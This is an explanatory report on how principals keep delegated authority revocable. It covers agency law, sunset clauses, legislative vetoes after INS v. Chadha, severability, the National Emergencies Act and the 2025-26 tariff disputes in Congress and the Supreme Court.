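# Sunset clauses, legislative vetoes and recall powers: how delegated authority is kept revocable

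## Delegated authority and what it takes to get it back

Delegation is the transfer of authority from one person or body, the principal, to another, the delegate, who then decides or acts in the principal's place. The principal may be a legislature, an electorate, a company's shareholders, a government agency or a private individual. The delegate may be an agency, a president, an official, a company board or an automated system. Principals seldom intend the transfer to be permanent, and lawmakers have created several ways to keep it revocable. A sunset clause ends a law, power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A legislative veto allows a legislature, or part of it, to cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. Recall powers allow voters to remove an elected official before the term ends, and shareholders have similar powers over directors.

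People usually delegate because they lack skill or time. A car owner who cannot repair brakes, for example, asks a mechanic to do it. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text, uses an errand of this kind to show the limits of a delegate's authority. The delegate may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's aim, as the delegate reasonably understands it. An instruction to fix the brakes therefore covers ordering the parts but not opening a research laboratory to develop new braking technology. The owner stays in control throughout because the job is short and one phone call can stop it.

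Governments delegate for similar reasons but have less control over the result. Article I, Section 8 of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to lay taxes and duties, and Congress has passed parts of its tariff power to the President by statute. One reason to delegate is speed. *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research agency, points out that requiring Congress to approve each executive action reduces the executive's flexibility on urgent matters, and that other business may prevent a vote even when members agree with the proposal. Another reason is the difficulty of writing sufficiently detailed laws. Justice Byron White warned in 1983 that if Congress refused to delegate, it would face "a hopeless task" in writing laws specific enough for every circumstance.

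Delegation also lets members of Congress avoid blame, since they don't have to defend a tariff at home if they never voted on it. This motive is hard to prove, but there is some evidence of it. *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when a resolution against the tariffs approached the House floor in February 2026, the Speaker engineered a rules change to keep members from voting on it. His stated reason was that Congress should wait for a pending court ruling.

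### Four ways of taking authority back

A principal who wants authority back can let it expire, block a single decision, withdraw the power, or remove the person who holds it. A car owner can likewise wait for the garage to finish the job, refuse an expensive part, call off the work, or take the car to another garage. These methods differ in how much of the original delegation remains afterward.

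Expiry ends the authority however the delegate has used it. A delegate who wants to continue then depends on the principal for renewal. The Congressional Research Service considers this the main attraction of sunset clauses, because it gives agencies a reason to cooperate before the date arrives. However, the legislature must find time to re-examine powers even if it is satisfied with them.

A legislative veto cancels one decision but leaves the delegate free to make the next. Congress first wrote one into a statute in 1932. The effect of a veto power depends heavily on whether a decision stands or is cancelled when nobody votes on it.

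Withdrawal takes away the power but leaves the office-holder in place, and it also ends the uses of the power that the principal liked. Removal, whether by dismissal, impeachment, a recall election or a shareholder vote, changes the office-holder but leaves the power intact. It helps when the problem was the person, but it does not fix a grant that was too broad, because the successor receives the same power.

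### When authority is retrievable

A principal that has one of these tools may still be unable to get its authority back in practice. Authority counts as retrievable here if the principal has a legal power to take it back, can use that power even if the delegate opposes it, would know in time that it needed to, and could do without the delegate afterwards. This test is the report's own and is not used in courts or statutes.

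The questions are separate because a principal can lose authority through law, politics, ignorance or dependence, and a remedy for one does little for the others. For example, a principal with the legal right to dismiss its only competent engineer may reasonably hesitate to do so.

In 2008 San Francisco suspended Terry Childs, a senior network engineer who held the passwords to its FiberWAN network, which more than 65 city departments used. Nobody seriously doubted that the city had the power to suspend him, but he withheld the passwords, and for 12 days, according to Courthouse News, no one could get into the network to administer it. He had also taken the backup configurations. Shaw Law Group's *Court of Appeal* (2013), a lawyer's summary of the later appeal, adds that he had built up his control against management's wishes and had refused its requests for the passwords at different times.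 He said that some of the configurations were his intellectual property and that handing over the passwords risked disclosing them. He had also stored the configurations so that a power failure would erase them.

The city had the legal power to revoke Childs's authority, but his opposition was enough to block it for nearly two weeks. It also could not administer the network without him, although service never went down. Managers had been in dispute with Childs for years and knew he was refusing requests. Yet *A city locked out of its own data network*, a Christian Science Monitor report from the time, describes officials who had not expected the lockout and discovered it only after it had happened.

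A jury convicted Childs in 2010 under a state law against denying computer services to authorised users. He received a four-year sentence and had to pay more than $1.4 million in restitution. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the restitution in October 2013, as the ABA Journal reported in *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says*. The sentence may deter other engineers, but it came two years too late to help the city regain access to its network.

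### Revocation in the law of agency

San Francisco's legal position was strong because private law firmly favors the principal by default. The common law of agency governs relationships in which one person acts on another's behalf and under the other's control. It covers employees, brokers, lawyers and even a mechanic ordering parts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the standard modern summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in 2006. American courts rely heavily on the Restatement, though it is not a statute and state law can depart from it.

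Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal can end a delegate's actual authority by making the revocation known to the delegate, and the revocation takes effect when the delegate has notice of it. The rule applies "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, so even a promise never to revoke does not preserve the authority. A principal who breaks such a promise may owe damages for breach of contract, but the delegate cannot insist on continuing to act.

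Authority can also end without being revoked. It ends on the terms the two sides agreed, or when circumstances change so much that the delegate should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. It also ends when an individual principal dies or loses legal capacity and the delegate has the required notice. The common law's default is therefore that authority stops once the principal can no longer supervise or revoke it, though a written instrument made in advance can preserve it through incapacity.

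There are two large exceptions, and the more common one protects third parties. Apparent authority is a person's power to bind a principal because a third party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the person is authorised. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party's belief is no longer reasonable.

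Suppose a delivery firm tells a parts supplier that a certain mechanic buys on the firm's account, and later dismisses the mechanic. If nobody tells the supplier and the mechanic orders more brake discs, the firm will probably have to pay for them. California has a similar protection by statute. The version in Justia's *Civil Code Section 2355-2357* makes a good-faith transaction binding if the other side had no actual knowledge of the revocation. The justification, as Singapore Law Watch explains, is that commerce would be slower and more expensive if everyone had to verify an agent's actual authority before dealing. A principal who revokes authority therefore has to tell everyone who has been relying on it, which is difficult without a record of who they are.

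The other exception covers powers that a delegate holds to protect itself or a third person. A borrower might pledge shares to a bank and give the bank power to sell them if the loan goes unpaid. Although this looks like a principal authorising an agent, the power exists to protect the bank against the borrower, and it would be worthless if the borrower could cancel it on the day of default. Section 3.12 calls this a power given as security and distinguishes it from an agent's ordinary authority. Unless the parties agree otherwise, section 3.13 lets it survive both revocation and the borrower's loss of capacity. It ends when the borrower discharges the debt, when exercising it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the party it protects gives it up. A proxy to vote shares can also be irrevocable where legislation permits it. Anyone drafting a revocable grant therefore has reason to examine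 closely any request by a delegate for a stake of its own in the authority, since the common law treats such a stake as a ground for irrevocability.

### Congress, the veto and the two-thirds vote

When Congress delegates power by statute, it generally needs another statute to withdraw that power. The delegate is often the President, who can veto the new statute.

A bill must pass both the 435-member House of Representatives and the 100-member Senate (bicameralism), then go to the President (presentment). A joint resolution follows the same route and has the same force as a bill, whereas a concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never goes to the President. The President can sign a measure or veto it by returning it with objections, but must accept or reject it whole. If he does nothing, it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, unless Congress has adjourned by then, in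 which case the measure dies. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto". Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate before they can pass.

Congress can override an ordinary veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass the measure again. If every member votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, and neither chamber has to hold the vote. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’*, Congress has overridden 112 of 2,599 vetoes since 1789, about one in 23. But more than 1,000 of those were pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override. It has overridden about one in 14 ordinary vetoes.

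Diedrich (2026) argues in *Delegation Running Ratchet* that a bare majority can hand power to the President, but taking it back will probably require a supermajority, because most presidents will veto a bill that shrinks their own authority. Justice Neil Gorsuch called this the "retrieval problem". The gap is narrower in the Senate, where an ordinary delegating bill already needs 60 votes to end debate and overriding a veto takes 67. In the House, the number of votes needed rises from 218 to 290.

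Recent votes in Congress suggest that the last votes needed to override a veto are hard to find even when the policy is popular. In December 2025 President Trump vetoed two bills, one for a water pipeline in Colorado and one on tribal land in Florida, neither of which took any power from the President. Both had passed Congress unanimously (Reuters, *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*). In January 2026 the House failed to override either veto, with 35 Republicans voting to override the first and 24 the second (AP, *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado*).

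By law, Congress can vote to end a national emergency declared by a president, under fast-track rules that prevent a filibuster. It passed such a resolution in 2019, but Trump vetoed it on 15 March and the House sustained the veto (Congressional Research Service, *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*). He also vetoed a second attempt to end the same emergency. In February 2026, after the Speaker's rules change failed, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canada tariffs. Overriding a veto with the same number of members voting would have taken 287 votes.

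Nine days after that vote, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute the President had relied on for the tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. On that reading, Congress had never granted the power and so did not have to retrieve it. In a separate opinion quoted in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026), Gorsuch wrote that a power wrongly read into a statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve".

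That goes a little far. Gorsuch himself allowed that Congress might use its control over spending to influence a president or persuade him not to veto a bill, and an article in Lawfare argues that Congress has various ways to resist a president who threatens a veto. Because the President must sign or veto a bill as a whole, Congress can attach a provision he opposes to a bill he needs. Congress also overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the annual defence policy bill, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But large majorities in both parties wanted that bill for its own sake, which is rarely true of a resolution stripping a president of a single power.

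The delegate may also have several grants of authority to choose from. By September 2026 the President had imposed new tariffs on Canada under a different, nearly century-old law. Everett (2026), in *Why the Senate won’t vote to repeal new Canada tariffs*, reported that individual senators cannot force a floor vote on tariffs imposed under this law. Whatever his reason for choosing it, senators who opposed the new tariffs lost even the chance to send the President a resolution he would have vetoed.

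## Deciding what happens if nobody acts

Anyone who writes a grant of authority must decide what happens to the delegate's decisions if the principal does nothing. This default matters a great deal because legislatures often fail to vote, even on questions that most members care about. A grant can let each decision stand unless the principal disapproves it, or hold each decision back until the principal approves it. Opponents of a decision must find the votes under the first rule, while its supporters must find them under the second.

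Congress did not need to act to keep the worldwide emergency tariffs of 2025, as the Congressional Research Service explained to members. Members who objected would have to get a joint resolution enacted or amend the underlying statute.

### Approval and disapproval

In the United States, the President's veto widens the gap between the two rules. If Congress has kept the right to disapprove an agency's decision by joint resolution, the President will probably veto the resolution, since his own administration made the decision. The resolution's supporters will then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. If the decision instead needs a joint resolution of approval, the President has little reason to veto it, and either chamber can stop the decision by voting no or by never holding a vote.

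The Congressional Research Service sets out this reasoning in its guide to oversight mechanisms, and also describes cases in which a disapproval rule is still useful. The presidency may have changed hands since the decision, and the new President may be glad to see it cancelled. The decision may come from a body whose policy the President does not control. A President may also dislike the resolution but conclude that vetoing it would be too politically damaging.

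Some statutes reduce the effects of the delay that approval rules cause. Some do this by combining approval and disapproval rules. A decision takes effect at the end of a review period unless Congress disapproves it, but Congress can also approve it early so that it takes effect at once. Others let the delegate act provisionally during the review. For example, when a President asks Congress to cancel spending it has already approved, the Impoundment Control Act lets him withhold the money in some circumstances while Congress considers the request.

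### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the default can matter. Political scientists often place policies on a line and assume that each person wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their preferred point. Suppose the line runs from 0 (no tariffs) to 10 (very high tariffs), and current policy is at 5. The median legislator, whose vote decides a simple majority, prefers 4. The President and just over a third of the legislators in each chamber prefer 8.

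The model also assumes that both chambers have the same mix of opinion, that everyone knows what the others want, that legislators always have time to vote, and that nobody trades votes on tariffs for votes on something else. Congress has passed a law that lets the President set policy anywhere on the line.

If Congress can cancel the President's choice only by passing another law, he moves policy to 8. A majority prefers 5 and passes a bill to restore it. He vetoes the bill, and enough legislators agree with him to prevent an override. Policy stays at 8, although most legislators prefer the policy they had before they delegated.

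Now suppose either chamber can cancel the President's choice by itself. It would cancel a move to 8 or to 6, because the median legislator prefers 5 to both. The President gains nothing by trying, so policy stays at 5. Requiring legislative approval has the same result, because the median legislator would reject anything above 5. Legislators still don't get the 4 their median member wants, because that would take a law and the President would veto it.

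An expiry date produces a mix of these results. The President moves policy to 8 and keeps it there until his power lapses. He then needs a new law to renew the power, and the median legislator has no reason to vote for one. If the original law makes the President's measures lapse along with the power, policy returns to 5. If it lets them outlive the power, policy stays at 8, and opponents again need a law that the President will veto.

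When only a new law can cancel a decision, how far the President can go depends on the preference of the legislator whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority needed to override his veto. If that legislator preferred 6 instead of 8, the President could go only as far as 6 without being overridden.

Required approval also protects the legislature less well when the existing policy is bad. If policy had been at 1, the median legislator at 4 would accept any proposal up to almost 7, since 7 is as far from 4 as 1 is. The President would then get most of what he wanted. This is a particular problem for emergency powers, because presidents ask for approval when doing nothing looks worst.

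The least realistic assumption is that legislators always have time to vote. When they don't, a disapproval rule leaves in place decisions that a large majority would have cancelled, and an approval rule blocks decisions that a majority would have supported.

### The REINS Act

A federal agency's rule generally takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. Some members of Congress have been trying since 2009 to reverse this default. One version of their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act* (REINS Act), would give major rules "no force or effect" unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval. Major rules are, broadly, those with the largest economic effects.

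Brookings' *Losing hold of the REINS* traces the idea to a bill Representative Geoff Davis of Kentucky introduced in October 2009, which eventually drew 84 Republican cosponsors. The House passed versions in 2011 and 2013, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, but Congress has never enacted one.

The main argument for the Act is accountability. The Cato Institute argues that administrations of both parties have used regulations to carry out policies that Congress had failed to approve, and that members of Congress have become less accountable for the results. Requiring approval would make it harder for them to avoid blame, because a major rule could not take effect without their votes.

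The practical objection is that Congress may not be able to handle the work. Just Security points out that under recent versions of the bill, if Congress fails to approve a major rule, it cannot consider the same rule again that session. A rule could therefore fail because Congress was busy, and the agency would have to wait to try again.

The constitutional dispute is whether an approval requirement amounts to a legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a one-chamber veto because it changed people's legal rights without passage by both chambers and presentment to the president. Opponents of the REINS Act say it would have the same effect, since either chamber could block a major rule by refusing to approve it. Dissenting members made this argument in committee reports in 2011, 2013 and 2015.

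Defenders reply that under the Act the law changes only when a rule takes effect, which would require the approval of both chambers and the President's signature. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote after *Chadha* that a system of required approval would be constitutional for this reason. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* rejects the one-chamber objection on the same ground, though it argues that the Act is invalid for other reasons.

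The two sides disagree about whether an agency's major rule would be a law awaiting approval or only a proposal. Some supporters say the Act would withdraw agencies' power to make major rules and leave them free to suggest rules to Congress. Opponents answer that agencies would still have to put major rules through the same procedures as every other rule, possibly including court review, which would make little sense if major rules were only suggestions. No court has ruled on the question because the Act is still a bill.

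The defenders seem to have the better argument on *Chadha*'s own terms, because a chamber that does nothing leaves the law unchanged. Drafters can still reduce the risk, though. The Congressional Research Service suggests approval procedures are safest when they apply to genuine proposals, and riskier when Congress adds them to a power the executive already has and keeps.

### The National Emergencies Act

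The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president declares a national emergency, which unlocks special powers in other statutes. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, so a simple majority in both chambers would have been enough. *Chadha* made such resolutions unenforceable, and in 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. The President could still declare emergencies as before, but ending one against his will now took a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

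Under the Act, an emergency also lapses on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress, according to the U.S. House's official manual, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. This one-year limit is a weak restraint because the President, whose power it limits, also controls renewal. Dozens of emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) remain in force. The oldest is a response to the Iranian hostage crisis, which began in 1979.

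The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020) describes a fast track that Congress created for resolutions to end an emergency. Its deadlines are meant to let a simple majority reach a final vote in each chamber. In the House, members can move to take a resolution away from a committee that has held it for 15 calendar days. The report also describes a review of continuing emergencies every six months.

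The fast track worked for the 2019 resolution to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House passed it by 245 votes to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed it. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the 286 it needed. In the terms of the example, most legislators wanted policy back at 5, but more than a third of the House was content with 8.

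The votes on the tariff emergencies were closer. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the Canada emergency, with one senator not voting, according to the Congressional Record. Later that month, a resolution against the worldwide tariffs failed on a 49 to 49 tie. In the autumn the Senate passed three resolutions against tariff emergencies in a single week, including one against the worldwide tariffs. None drew more than 52 votes, far too few to override a veto. *Republican-Held Senate Votes Against Trump Administration Trade Policies*, an account by the Metals Service Center Institute, a trade association, quoted a prediction that the Speaker was unlikely to bring the worldwide-tariff resolution to a House vote.

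The Speaker could keep such resolutions off the floor because each chamber can override the fast track by changing its own rules, without passing a law. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) describes how Republican leaders arranged in March 2025 for days to stop counting as calendar days for this purpose. The 15 days therefore never passed, and Representative Gregory Meeks could not force votes on the Mexico and Canada emergencies.

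In April 2025 the Republican-controlled House suspended, until 30 September, the fast-track procedures for challenging the worldwide tariffs, according to an editor's note to Reynolds and Anderson (2025), *Can Congress Reverse Trump's Tariffs?* Democrats also waived these procedures twice in 2021, when they controlled the House.

Meeks also introduced the resolution on Canada, which the House passed by 219 to 211 in February 2026 with only one Democrat opposed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) expected Trump to veto it if the Senate passed it too. A year of votes had shown that opponents had a narrow majority in each chamber, which would have been enough to cancel the emergency under the 1976 rule but was not enough under the rule that replaced it.

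The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill in Congress, would reverse the default by ending a national emergency automatically after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it (Aftergood, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, 2019). The version from the Office of Rep. Chip Roy (*ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026) would also require an enacted resolution of approval for each renewal, so a president could no longer extend an emergency by notice alone.

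The President could still move policy to 8 on the line at once, but he would have to persuade the median legislator within a month. This seems to suit emergencies better than requiring approval in advance, because he can respond quickly but must still find the votes if he wants the power for longer.

### How the emergency tariffs ended

The Supreme Court, not Congress, ended the IEEPA tariffs. Small businesses and twelve states had sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The statute lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, but the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The provision also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax. The Court concluded that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant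 to include them.

The justices disagreed about whether the difficulty of recovering power should affect how courts read statutes, and by how much. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined on this point only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before it uses a power of great importance. He wrote that, on the government's reading, a president could gain the power to impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency that no court could review, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain him. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. Because only three justices supported Roberts's remarks about the veto, they do not bind later courts.

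Gorsuch thought that the difficulty of retrieving power helped to justify the doctrine, and he found support in older cases where courts read powers of attorney narrowly. In an English case of 1827, a principal had authorised an agent to act generally on his behalf, but the court held that the agent could not accept debts in his name because the document did not expressly allow it. The rule Gorsuch wanted is another kind of default, under which Congress keeps the power if its words are unclear.

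Barrett agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but objected to reading statutes narrowly to protect Congress from the President. If the Constitution lets Congress hand over a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" A court that always chose the narrower reading would sometimes take away authority that Congress had meant to give.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought Congress was less helpless than this. He wrote that it has sometimes taken back broad powers, and that either chamber can refuse to fund the government unless the President accepts limits. "Congress holds the cards," he concluded. His examples included a 1973 ban on funding further combat in Indochina and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Both laws did take back power, but presidents signed them, so they show that Congress can sometimes win a president's consent,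 not that it can act without it. The tariff votes are better evidence of what happens when a president is actively using a power and wants to keep it.

Even the successful lawsuit was slow. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains. Importers therefore kept paying until the final ruling. Kavanaugh noted that the Court did not say whether or how the government should refund the billions of dollars it had collected.

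He also doubted that the decision would restrict future presidents much, and listed five other statutes that might support similar tariffs. The new tariffs on Canada in September 2026 suggest that he was right. The court could only decide what one statute meant, and could not give Congress a working way to cancel tariffs under the others.

### Open-ended mandates at the United Nations

The United Nations Security Council has a stricter version of the same problem. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the other members cannot override the veto. If the Council authorises sanctions or the use of force without an end date, the authorisation generally continues until the Council passes another resolution to end it. One permanent member can therefore keep it in force even if the other 14 members want it to stop. Some international lawyers call this the "reverse veto".

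An end date shifts the advantage of the veto to permanent members who want a mandate to end, because the mandate lapses unless the Security Council renews it and any permanent member can block the renewal. A permanent member with doubts about a mandate therefore has good reason to insist on an end date before it lets the first resolution pass. If it waits, any other permanent member can veto adding one.

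## Reserving a veto over single decisions: INS v. Chadha

An end date does not block a bad decision that the delegate makes before that date. For half a century Congress used the legislative veto to block such decisions. The Supreme Court ruled the veto unconstitutional in 1983, but Congress still writes it into statutes and agencies often obey it.

### Hoover's bargain

The idea of the legislative veto came from President Herbert Hoover, who wanted to merge and reorganise federal agencies but expected Congress to ignore his bills or amend them beyond recognition. In 1929 he suggested that Congress delegate the job to him and keep a right to reject the results. This became law in June 1932 (Fisher 1993, *The Legislative Veto*). Hoover could reorganise by executive order, and each order took effect after 60 days unless either chamber passed a resolution against it.

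These terms suited Hoover, because Congress could not amend his orders, filibuster them or stall them in committee. But he had not yet used the power when he lost the 1932 election. In December he issued 11 orders consolidating 58 government activities, and in January the House rejected all of them. Five days later he vetoed a bill that gave a congressional committee control over large tax refunds. He attached an opinion from his Attorney General that also questioned whether the reorganisation veto was constitutional.

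Franklin Roosevelt at first received the same power without a veto. When he asked Congress to renew it in 1937, he proposed that Congress could reject his plans only by joint resolution, which he could veto. Members of the House objected that they would be giving the power away by a simple majority but would need two-thirds to get it back. Roosevelt then accepted a veto by concurrent resolution, which became law in 1939. Because he wanted the emergency authority in the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, he signed it without publicly objecting to a provision that let Congress end that authority by concurrent resolution. Privately, he called the provision "clearly unconstitutional".

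The vetoes differed in how many members of Congress had to agree. A one-house veto required a simple resolution, which passes only one chamber. A two-house veto required a concurrent resolution. A committee veto let a few members block a decision or required their approval in advance. Committee vetoes spread during the Second World War, when Congress could not pass a law for every naval base. From 1944, the Secretary of the Navy had to "come into agreement" with the Naval Affairs committees before acquiring or leasing land.

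Congress used the legislative veto far more in the 1970s, when Democratic majorities wanted to delegate power to Republican presidents without losing control of it. According to Postell's *Chevron and Chadha* (2026), the 1975 energy law alone contained more than a dozen vetoes, and the total by 1983 was between 200 and 300. In 1976 a bill to extend the veto to agency rules across the government fell two votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under a fast procedure.

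### The case

One of the older vetoes covered deportation. Before 1940, an immigrant liable to deportation could get relief only if Congress passed a private bill. Congress then let the Attorney General suspend deportations, subject to a veto by both chambers, and later by either one.

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States from Kenya in 1966 on a student visa, with a British passport. When the visa expired in 1972, neither Kenya nor Britain would accept him as a citizen. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because he met the statutory tests. He had lived in the country for more than seven years, was of good moral character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported.

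The government reported the suspension to Congress, as the law required. Either chamber then had until the end of its next session to object. If neither did, the Attorney General had to cancel the deportation proceedings. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Representative Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others on 12 December 1975, a week before the session ended. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six did not meet the hardship test. The House passed the resolution on 16 December without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy to read. According to the Congressional Research Service, Eilberg obscured the fact that the resolution would overturn the Attorney General's decision.

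The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) agreed with Chadha that the veto was unconstitutional but concluded that it had no power to disregard the House, so it ordered his deportation. The House and Senate sent their own lawyers to defend the statute. Chadha won in the appeals court in 1980 and in the Supreme Court on 23 June 1983.

### What the justices disagreed about

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, asked whether the House resolution was an act of lawmaking. If it was, it was invalid, because it had neither passed the Senate nor gone to the President. Burger's test was whether it changed the legal position of anyone outside Congress. It did, since Chadha could have stayed in the country without it.

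Burger added that, without the veto provision, Congress could have forced Chadha's deportation only by passing a law. He also noted that the Constitution spells out the few occasions when one chamber may act alone, such as when the House impeaches an official. He concluded that Congress must abide by a delegation of power until it changes the law, and he accepted that this would make government clumsier.

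Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but wanted a narrower ruling. He reasoned that the House had done a court's job by deciding whether six named people met a legal standard, without the rules and procedures that bind a court. That reasoning would have left open whether legislative vetoes over agency regulations, arms sales and war powers were constitutional.

Justice White, in dissent, wrote that the ruling left Congress with "a Hobson's choice" between refusing to delegate and handing its lawmaking role to the executive branch and independent agencies. He wrote that the decision would void nearly 200 statutory provisions, in more laws than the Court had struck down in its history.

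White also thought that Burger's reasoning would make ordinary agency rulemaking unconstitutional, since agencies routinely change people's legal rights without a vote in either chamber. If such rulemaking is constitutional, he argued, Congress should be able to reserve a check on it. Burger answered in a footnote that an agency acting under a statute is executing the law, even when the result resembles lawmaking. On this view, the Attorney General was executing the law when he suspended Chadha's deportation, but the House was legislating when it reversed his decision. The better defence of the distinction is that the Attorney General had to apply criteria written into a statute, while the House could reject a suspension for any reason or none.

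### What happens to the power when the veto falls

If a court strikes down a veto attached to a grant of power, it must decide whether the grant survives without it. Lawyers call this question severability, and it probably matters more to someone drafting a revocable grant than whether the veto is valid. If the veto is severable, the delegate keeps the power without the condition, which is more than the principal agreed to give.

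Justice William Rehnquist raised this in a separate dissent, which White joined. Congress had repeatedly refused to give the executive unrestricted power over deportations, so Rehnquist thought it would never have granted the suspension power without the veto. In his view, if the veto was unconstitutional, the suspension power was invalid too, and Chadha would still face deportation. Rehnquist concluded that Chadha had no standing to sue, since winning could not help him.

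The majority disagreed. The immigration statute contained a clause preserving the rest of the law if a court struck out any part, which the majority took to create a presumption in favour of severing. It also found that the suspension system could operate without the veto. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Court again severed a veto, this time from the Airline Deregulation Act, and kept the rest of the law. It did not hold that every veto is severable, but lower courts have generally reached that result.

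The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, later the basis for the 2025 tariffs, also had a legislative veto when Congress passed it in 1977. After *Chadha*, Congress lost the veto but presidents kept the emergency powers. In *Unsafe Defaults in Statutory Severability Analysis*, Gaynor argues that courts have consistently enlarged executive power in this way when a statute does not specify what happens if a check is invalid.

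One exception is a 1974 law that let the President delay spending Congress had approved, subject to a one-house veto. In 1986 the Reagan administration used these delays to help meet deficit targets, and those who lost money sued. In *City of New Haven v. United States*, federal courts held that Congress would not have granted the power without the veto, so they struck down both. Congress wrote the result into law in 1987. Presidents could still delay spending for routine management reasons, but not simply because they disagreed with the budget.

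Drafters can try to secure the New Haven result in advance with an inseverability clause, which states that the delegated power ends if a court strikes down the veto. Such a clause gives the delegate a reason not to challenge the veto, because it would lose the power if it won. The Congressional Research Service recommends that legislators who include a veto also state whether it is severable.

The clause also has drawbacks. It can remove a power that people outside the dispute depend on, as Chadha depended on the suspension. It also takes effect only after a court ruling. If an agency ignores a veto and nobody with standing sues, the agency keeps the power and its decision stands.

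### Attempts to keep a smaller veto

Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, the ruling in *Consumers Union v. FTC* against a two-house veto over the Federal Trade Commission's rules. The decision showed that a veto by both chambers was still invalid if the President had no role, and that independent agencies, which presidents do not directly control, were not an exception.

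In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court applied similar reasoning to an official. A deficit law had given the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the power to order budget cuts that the President had to carry out. Because Congress could remove him, the Court treated his power to execute the law as a form of congressional veto. The Court explained that after Congress passes a law, it can control how the executive carries it out only indirectly, by passing another law.

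Congress then tried giving a veto to a board of its own members. A 1986 law transferred Washington's two main airports to a new authority and let a Board of Review veto the authority's decisions. The board consisted of nine members of Congress, officially serving as individuals who represented airport users. Opponents of aircraft noise sued over a plan to develop one of the airports, although the board had chosen not to veto it. In 1991 the Supreme Court held the board unconstitutional because it let Congress get around *Chadha*.

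The airport law contained a safeguard that worked much like an inseverability clause. If a court order stopped the board from acting, the airport authority could not make any decision that it had to submit to the board. Striking down the check therefore left the authority with less freedom, and Congress had to amend the arrangement for the authority to work normally. It did so the same year.

### Making the delegate wait

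The clearest legal substitute for a veto is a report-and-wait rule. The agency tells Congress what it plans to do, then waits for a fixed period, perhaps 45 days, before doing it. Congress can use the time to pass a law or to persuade the agency to change its plans. *Chadha* cited such rules with approval. President Carter had announced in 1978 that he would treat all legislative vetoes as report-and-wait rules, considering Congress's view and then deciding for himself.

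A waiting period ensures that Congress learns of a decision before it takes effect, but gives Congress no new power to stop it. Drafters have to specify when the period starts and whether it counts only days when Congress is in session, since a period of calendar days can run out during a recess.

The law is less settled when Congress can trigger or lengthen the delay. One statute sets a 30-day wait and extends it if Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, first while the President considers the resolution and again if he vetoes it. The extension arguably changes the legal position of people outside Congress without a new law, which *Chadha* forbids, but it also gives Congress time to use the procedure that *Chadha* requires. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such an extension.

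Lower courts have ruled both ways on related questions. A 1984 law lets a losing bidder for a government contract protest to the Comptroller General. A protest generally freezes the contract during his review, and he can recommend a remedy but cannot impose one. The Third Circuit upheld the freeze in *Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, as did the Ninth Circuit in *Lear Siegler v. Lehman*. Both courts relied on the freeze's time limit and the agency's power to override it for urgent reasons.

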